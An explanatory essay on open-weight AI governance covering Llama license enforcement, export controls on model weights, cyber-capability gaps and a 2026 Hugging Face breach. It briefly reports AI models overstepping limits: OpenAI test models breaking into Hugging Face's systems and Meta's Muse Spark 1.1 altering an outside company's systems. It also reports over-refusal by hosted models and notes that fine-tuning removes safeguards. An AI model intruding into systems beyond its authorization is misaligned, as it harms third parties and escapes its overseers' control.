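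Meta would therefore probably have to sue for breach of contract, which is a state-law claim. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that amount to copyright under another name, including claims over some material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise, a company could use its terms of service to restrict material that Congress had left free for everyone to use.

Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that came in the box with a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, claimed that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. The Second Circuit rejected that claim in 2022, holding that it was really about copying lyrics Genius did not own. In 2024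 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled against the social media company X in a dispute over scraped posts, writing that X was trying to build "its own private copyright system" over material it didn't own. Llama 4's license sends disputes to California's courts, so Meta would have to address Alsup's reasoning, though other judges there need not follow it.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the most vulnerable to preemption, because they are closest to a private copyright. A ban on impersonating people or writing malware protects something other than control over copying, and even Alsup accepted that state privacy laws should survive preemption. Of the terms in Llama's license, a court is therefore most likely to uphold the safety terms, provided that the person Meta sues agreed to them.

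### Who has agreed

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that Meta doesn't need to own anything to make a contract. It had no duty to give anyone the file, so it can ask for promises in exchange for the download. People who get Llama from official sources must click to accept the terms, which usually creates a binding contract. Henderson and Lemley think some narrow safety terms could be enforceable against a person who actually agreed to them.

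The reply is much weaker for someone who gets the weights elsewhere. Meta tries to bind these people by treating use as acceptance and requiring anyone who shares the model to include the license. A company that received the license with the file, read it and used the model anyway might well be bound. But many re-uploaded copies lack the original terms, and Meta would have to prove where the defendant's copy came from. In 2024 Meta lost a similar argument about its own websites. A court rejected its claim that Bright Data, a data-collection company, had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could collect public posts without logging in.

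Meta might not find it worthwhile to sue even after a clear breach. It gave the weights away, so it lost no license fee, and a scam written with Llama harms someone else. A court order to stop would be more useful than damages, but only if the court can find and punish the defendant.

AI companies also have a reason to avoid winning such a case. They train their models on text from websites, many of which now have terms that forbid it. If a court held that terms of this kind are generally enforceable, the websites could use the ruling against the AI companies.

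Other laws give developers little help in enforcing these conditions. Some lawyers have suggested that removing a model's safeguards could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law, but Henderson and Lemley think this argument is weak for downloaded weights because the developer has already given the user the entire model. The Copyright Office has concluded that getting around a model's safeguards does not break the federal ban on circumventing copyright locks.

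### The enforcement record

As of their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. Cooley's August 2026 guidance treats the license as the first legal issue a company should check, but cites no case in which a developer enforced one. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that the terms are unenforceable, since developers can settle disputes privately. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms.

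Developers have had opportunities to enforce their licenses. People have used Stable Diffusion on a large scale to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The model's licenses ban harassment, but its developers did not sue these users. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that produce such images, some of them with altered open models. The city relied on California's unfair competition law, which does not depend on who owns the weights. By June 2025, the city reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California.

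Hosting sites can also remove a model file under their own rules, without a court order and whether or not the developer has a copyright in it. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from its payment processors.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of Llama's terms came to light in November 2024, when Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used a 13-billion-weight version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Some of them worked at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. Meta learned of the project because the researchers had described it in a paper that June. An army that wanted to hide such a tool would not have published it.

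Meta said that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorized and contrary to its policy. It also called the role of a single, outdated Llama model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Meta had a point about ChatBIT, since the researchers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues and Reuters could not confirm how well it worked. But the license would have been just as hard to enforce against a better tool. Meta could have ended the researchers' license and told them to delete the model, but it could not have checked whether they did, and no California court could have forced the Chinese army to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as evidence that the availability of weights matters more than the legal restrictions on them.

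Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It later extended this to several allied countries. Meta did this by granting exceptions, and the Llama 4 policy of April 2025 still bans military use. The ban now works as a way for Meta to choose which armies may use Llama, but only among those that ask. Lockheed Martin could have downloaded the weights like anyone else, yet as a large American contractor it had good reasons to get permission. The Chinese researchers had none. (Anthropic has also set limits on military use of its models, but it has not published their weights.)

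### What the conditions can still do

Developers rely on licenses partly because the technical safeguards in downloaded weights are easy to remove. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, and Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing three percent of the weights was enough. Özcan and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards accidentally, and that standard tests often miss the change. A separate filter is even easier to defeat, because the holder can leave it out. Researchers are looking for ways to make tampering harder, but nobody can yet prevent it reliably.

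The license therefore adds almost no protection against a determined criminal or a foreign army. It has more effect on companies with something to lose. They may follow terms they could defeat in court, because a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Cooley advises clients to check the license before using an open-weight model and, if they got the weights through an intermediary, to trace the file's history. Such caution probably keeps some businesses from using Llama in ways Meta has banned.

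A license can also help hosts decide what to remove, because a list of banned uses gives a cloud company or a model-sharing site a reason to act. Most people would find a large model hard to run without one of these services, though that dependence is weakening. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model with 816 billion weights that runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers.

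The terms also affect who is held responsible for misuse. An explicit ban makes it harder for users to claim that they thought a use was allowed. Llama 4's license also makes users responsible for the risks of using the model and for any claims that others bring against Meta because of that use. This protects Meta but is less clearly good for safety, because it shifts liability for a harmful release away from the company that chose to release the model. People who were harmed and never agreed to the license could still try to sue Meta.

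Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, since a statute binds people who never accepted a license and comes from a public process. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, combines statute and license terms. Large providers must put hidden marks in AI-generated media and require licensees to keep the marking in place. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

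Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will work for open-weight models, because it relies on license terms that may be unenforceable. Their criticism seems too strong on one point. The statute itself requires the licensee to stop after revocation, so the state would not have to prove that the developer owns the weights. The state would still have to find the licensee, and the 96 hours begin only when the provider discovers what the licensee has done.

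## The 2026 Hugging Face investigation and the case for holding one's own weights

Law-abiding users can benefit from a developer's lack of control over downloaded weights, because nobody can cut off their access in an emergency. Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing site, faced such an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing broke into part of its systems. It began investigating without knowing who was behind the intrusion.

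According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models through APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June under the permissive MIT license, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines.

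Agents running on GLM-5.2 worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The logs contained stolen credentials, which never left the company's systems.

The comparison with days of work is an estimate by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. But OpenAI, which has little commercial reason to praise a rival's free model, confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and was already using open models to reconstruct it when the two companies' teams made contact (OpenAI, 2026).

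Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. That doesn't follow from the incident, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models that broke in. Hugging Face says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves.

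### Whether trusted access would have been enough

OpenAI and Anthropic already have a partial solution to blocked investigations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies let registered organizations use their most capable models for security work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the intrusion.

Joining the program earlier would probably have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals. Restricted access has worked well for other defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But an organization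 has to join before it needs help, and many victims will not have thought to do so.

Programs for organizations also do little for individuals. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) complains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the incident and switched him to a less capable model. He thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect.

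Even with trusted access, Hugging Face would have had to send its logs, including the credentials in them, to an outside company before it knew who had attacked it. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have sent them to the company whose models had broken in. That might have helped in this case, because OpenAI could have recognized the activity sooner, but a victim cannot count on that.

A provider can also withdraw a model, or a government can force it to. In June, the US government had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A security team that relied on either model would have needed a replacement at once, while a team running GLM-5.2 on its own machines would not have been affected.

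The main practical obstacle to holding one's own weights is hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights (Sivesind, 2026, *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*). Even at half a byte per weight, the file is about 372 gigabytes, more than ten times the size of Llama 3 70B at the same precision. An AI company has machines that can run a model this large, but a small hospital would probably have to rent them, and would then depend on an outside supplier again. If the hospital were attacked, a security firm with trusted access may be the better option. Larger organizations have good reason to want both arrangements, and Hugging Face ended up with both.

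### What nobody can do about GLM-5.2

Open weights give criminals the same independence. After the July intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. If someone used GLM-5.2 for a similar attack, Z.ai could take these steps only with its own copy, and it could not see who else was running the model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. The safeguards resisted trick prompts better than those of other Chinese open models, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get around them. Attackers need a model that will handle attack material, just as Hugging Face did for its investigation.

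There is already some evidence of harm from open models. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is hard to know how much the attacker would have achieved with other tools. The danger an open model adds depends largely on how it compares with what criminals can already get and on how long defenders have had to prepare.

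### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

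AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The seven-month figure comes from a longer test, in which a model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also have no staff or software defending them, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

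These results cover only cyber ability, but broader measurements are similar. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be on par with GPT-5.2's, which was six months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier cited outside data showing a general gap of four to eight months.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the unusually large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first evidence suggested they might not do so soon. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did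 so 20 times on average. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Z.ai's own scores, reported by Baptista and Chen at Reuters, put it slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding security flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likened GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The gap therefore seems to have stayed at around five months even after April's large advance.

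AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. When a closed model with a dangerous new ability appears, defenders have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. That is enough time to fix many known software flaws, but probably not enough to replace a hospital's old equipment or to write and start enforcing a law.

Defenders also need access to the closed models to make full use of that time. Hugging Face did not have suitable access in July, so closed models gave it very little advantage over attackers. This supports expanding trusted access more than it supports removing safeguards for everyone.

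Open-weight developers can add some preparation time by delaying publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine the model before releasing it under the MIT license. Two weeks is short compared with a five-month gap. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques still usually got past the safeguards.

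### Threats of sanctions and the campaign against a ban

In late July, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Trump administration threatened Chinese developers with penalties. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". American companies need a license to send controlled goods or technology to foreign organizations on the Entity List.

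The Hugging Face case suggests that American companies can still use a Chinese developer's models without a license after the developer is listed. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face, an American company, used its GLM-5.2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says instead that listing Chinese developers would in effect have barred such use. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy American chips, but it does not remove weights the developer has already published. Broader sanctions could deter more companies from using the models.

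The best case for strong measures is that the danger grows with each release and releases can't be undone. Penalties could at least make the next one less likely. Uren accepts much of this, and expects open models to become capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face before long. But he opposes an outright ban on foreign open models because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for defense. A ban would take them away from law-abiding companies without removing the copies criminals already have.

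Large technology companies campaigned against broad restrictions. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the signatories of an open letter supporting open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Nvidia's support is unsurprising because it sells the chips that people use to run such models. OpenAI's signature is more interesting because the company sells access to closed models. Uren cites a source close to the administration who claims that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

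Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". SiliconANGLE reports that he instead wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

### The exemption from White House testing

The White House did not adopt Amodei's proposal to test both kinds. In early August it showed technology companies a voluntary framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. It had not published the text, but three people familiar with the policy said the framework would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).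 The exemption would cover American open models and appears to cover Chinese ones too.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Chinese developers have little reason to join a voluntary American program, so its delays would mostly affect their American competitors. And if open models trail closed ones by several months, the government will usually have already tested closed models with similar abilities. But that second argument weakened nine days after the exemption was reported, when Z.ai announced a model that came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

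MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees with the industry that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that the campaign went too far by winning an exemption. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no sense in a rule that would exempt that version from testing because its weights would be public.

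Supporters of the exemption say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it. This reply is weak because a closed model's developer can watch for such fine-tuning and close the account. A better reply is that evaluators can test what a model can do without its safeguards, as AISI and CAISI did with the American models they compared to Kimi K3. This is most useful for an open model, because it is too late to act on a bad result after publication.

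MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. He argues that Hugging Face and the large cloud companies could refuse to carry them, which would push them into the parts of the internet where stolen credit cards are sold. As with leaked weights, this would hinder casual criminals far more than a foreign intelligence service. MacCarthy accepts that the United States would need China's cooperation.

### The House chairs' report

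By autumn, American companies had built Chinese open models into ordinary products. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, 6.1% of the businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp were paying for services that offer open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on the trend after a seven-month investigation.

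IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the lawmakers' findings. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

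The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because an engineer can find a radio on a cell tower, but a company may not know that a product it bought contains a renamed and modified Chinese model. The chairs also warn that such models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, so a company may not find a hidden flaw even if it holds the weights.

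The comparison is less convincing on dependence. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Airbnb's copies would keep working, though they would gradually fall behind newer ones. The committees concede that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include systematic testing of Chinese models, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. The report itself imposes no restrictions.

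If Congress adopted the ban on infrastructure use, a power company under attack might not be allowed to do what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. The company would need either an emergency exception or an American open model of similar ability. Meta's Muse Spark Open is one candidate, and it would also avoid the chairs' worries about Chinese influence.

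## US and Chinese export rules for model weights

The House chairs were worried about Chinese weights entering the United States, but the first US rule on model weights covered exports of American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Most of that rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created an export classification for model weights, 4E091. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hostile countries were already using AI, some of it American, for purposes such as mass surveillance.

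### What the 2025 rule covered

The new classification applied to the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS treated the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for ability. A developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but two models with the same count can differ considerably in ability.

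A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the export rule affected no existing model.

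Sending covered weights to any country required a license. BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient and its parent company were based in the United States or one of 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany. Under an exception, recipients from the allied countries did not need a license if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

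The rule also covered deemed exports, in which a foreign national gets access to the weights inside the United States, but it exempted permanent employees of American and allied companies. An Indian engineer permanently employed by an American lab could therefore have worked with the weights, while a company in India would have had little chance of getting them.

BIS also claimed authority over foreign models trained on US-controlled chips. If the French company Mistral had trained a large enough model on such chips, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. But it could have published them for anyone to download, because 4E091 did not cover open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, quotes BIS's reasoning that the benefits of published weights currently outweighed the risks. The post objects that this left most open development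 outside the controls.

### How an open release could free a closed model

BIS also excluded closed models that were weaker than the best open model, presumably because restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model. BIS again measured this by counting operations, so a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than the minimum needed to train a model as good as the best open one.

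Suppose one company has trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a rival has trained another with 3 × 10^26. A developer could match the best open model with 5 × 10^25 operations, so exporting the weights of either closed model requires a license. Then someone, possibly in China, publishes an open model that would take at least 2 × 10^26 operations to match. The smaller closed model is now below the minimum for control, so its weights immediately stop needing a license, without any decision by its owner or BIS. The rival's weights still need one.

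The test would have worked badly if open developers trained their models with little compute. The minimum can't be higher than the number of operations the open model's developer used, so an open model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could never exempt a closed model from control, however good it was. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, and by the same rule of thumb its training took about a thirtieth of the threshold. If an open model trained with as little compute had caught up with a leading closed one, the closed model would still have needed a license. Nobody can measure the minimum directly, so companies would have had to estimate it and hope that BIS agreed.

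Under a separate test, a closed model built from an open one was controlled only if the additional training made up over a quarter of all the computation that went into the model and also exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The minimum of 2.5 × 10^25 is about four times the operations used to train Llama 3 70B. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so this test would never have covered it.

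### How the rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

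Meanwhile the original 2025 rule remained in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to look into it. According to GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), Commerce had stopped enforcing the rule but had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also concluded that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the 2025 rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

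BIS formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, when a rule rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the removal already applies. The United States no longer has an export classification for model weights, but BIS can still tell an individual company that a particular model needs a license, as it told Anthropic in June.

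4E091 was law for 22 months and BIS never enforced it, so there is no record to show whether licensing weights works.

### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or critical information infrastructure.

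The proposal would restrict other AI exports without banning them completely. A secondhand account, China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026), says the restricted exports could include models with at least two trillion weights or with certain leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Alibaba could apparently let a customer in Singapore use a restricted model on servers in China, but would need permission to install the weights in Singapore. BIS had long treated hosted software similarly, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing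 Capabilities* (2026). The June order to Anthropic departed from that approach. The distinction helps a developer keep the power to stop its model because foreign customers never get a copy, but it doesn't help outsiders who want to inspect the weights.

Technology that is already public, through open releases or papers, is exempt, so Airbnb could keep using the Qwen models it has. But AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that developers would need the government's permission to publish the largest new models, something the American rule never required. If Beijing refused or delayed permission, American companies that build on Chinese models would stop getting new versions, even if Congress didn't ban the models.

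According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, and says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The reported criteria are better suited to protecting Chinese secrets than to preventing misuse. For example, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, has 744 billion weights, which would put it well below the size limit. The criterion about leading capabilities might still cover a model like it.

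The catalog was still a proposal at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Since October 16, a separate rule had required some transfers to be registered in advance, so the government could already learn about them before they happened.

### Secure storage

The most direct safety benefit of 4E091 would have been better security for weights abroad. Before using the exception for allies, an exporter had to make sure the receiving facility met BIS's standards for protecting data, defending AI systems against hackers and screening staff. Unlike trade secret law, an export rule can base its security standards on the danger to people other than the weights' owner.

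BIS (2025) gave companies a year to meet these storage standards, which would have become binding in January 2026, eight months after Commerce stopped enforcing the rule. The standards also left a large gap because they applied only to copies that went abroad. 4E091 did not require developers to improve security for weights kept in a badly guarded American data center, and export licensing does not prevent theft.

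### Safety testing as an export

Export rules can also hinder safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, December 2025) argues that American companies risk breaking the law when they test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, even if all the testing happens in the United States.

In biosecurity tests, experts ask a model to design pathogens or write lab protocols and record what it gets right. Some answers may contain export-controlled information. Many leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or European, so showing them such an answer can be a deemed export.

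The Commerce Department's rules cover proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, such as ricin. The State Department's stricter arms regulations cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. Even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponize anthrax might require authorization. Both sets of rules exempt public information, but that exemption doesn't cover a company's confidential test results. A model can also combine published facts into information that no publication contains.

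Getting permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their evaluations in weeks. A lab can postpone the release, keep foreign experts out of the tests or take the legal risk. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that some labs will test less.

The problem is probably narrower than that suggests. The Commerce rules let companies send certain biological technologies without a license to members of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western allies that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. This exception covers many of the experts in question. The Commerce and State Departments can also issue authorizations that last several years and allow repeated exchanges with named people, so a lab that applies early doesn't have to wait before every release. The State Department's regulations are the harder obstacle, because their exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia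 leave out biological agents.

Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a lab canceling a test or the government prosecuting an evaluator. Their best evidence that the problem is real comes from OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but a company that wanted to avoid testing would have little reason to ask for permission to test.

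The same laws can encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, the developer may be responsible for an illegal export, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. For this reason Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the rules and add a narrow exception for approved organizations, which would have to screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They also want BIS to confirm that good-faith testing does not count as helping to design a weapon, which US citizens are barred from doing anywhere in the world. These changes seem sensible, and the repeal of 4E091 did not make them less necessary, because the problem is the information that tests produce, which is still controlled.

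If BIS had enforced 4E091, evaluators who need white-box access would have faced another obstacle. Its staff exemption covered only permanent employees, so a visiting researcher from India would probably have needed a license to work with the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute could probably have received a copy under the exception for allies, but only if its facilities met the storage standards.

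### Where controls can still affect open weights

Neither the American rule nor the Chinese draft can retrieve weights once they are published, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

The supply of chips is one plausible chokepoint, and the November 2026 rule tightens it. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centers in other countries. Now an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The limit is roughly 760 high-end chips, based on the figure Morrison Foerster reports and the conversion in Perkins Coie's guide.

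A lab that can't rent enough chips may have to release its next model later or make it weaker. That could give defenders more time, but it would slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. More efficient training and distillation also weaken the restriction, since both let a lab do more with the chips it has.

A government could also step in just before publication, while one company still has the only copy, and test the model and refuse permission to publish if the results were bad. Just Security argues against using export controls for this, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse at home. The second objection is a good one, since an export rule might keep an American model from a foreign criminal but not from an American one. A rule that prevented publication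 would reach both, but in the United States it would raise a constitutional problem.

### Whether the government can license publication

First Amendment protection is strongest against "prior restraints", which require permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both under its export rules. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, but the case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because the court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

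The precedent also might not help someone who wants to publish weights, because the court relied on people's ability to read source code, and nobody can read weights that way. An opposing commentary in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and should count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, treating AI systems as tools people use to express themselves. The Constitution gives such tools some protection, but less than speech.

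The view that weights are tools seems the most convincing. A model can write essays, but it can also design proteins, and a law aimed at its ability to help build weapons has little to do with anyone's opinions. Developers would also find it awkward to argue that every number in the file is their own expression, since their copyright case is weak on the same question of human authorship. But the legal tests for free speech and copyright differ, and a court could protect the publication of weights as part of scientific communication without deciding that anyone wrote them.

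In 2025, BIS largely avoided the question of whether model weights are speech by not controlling the export of published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear, but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it ruled against Maryland's film censors and required a quick decision, prompt court review, and that the censor prove the film is unprotected. A safety regulator with good test results could easily meet similar requirements for weights, and they would make it harder for a government to hold back a model because it disliked the developer.

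## The June 2026 export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide by sending a private letter, without first publishing a rule, holding a hearing or going to court.

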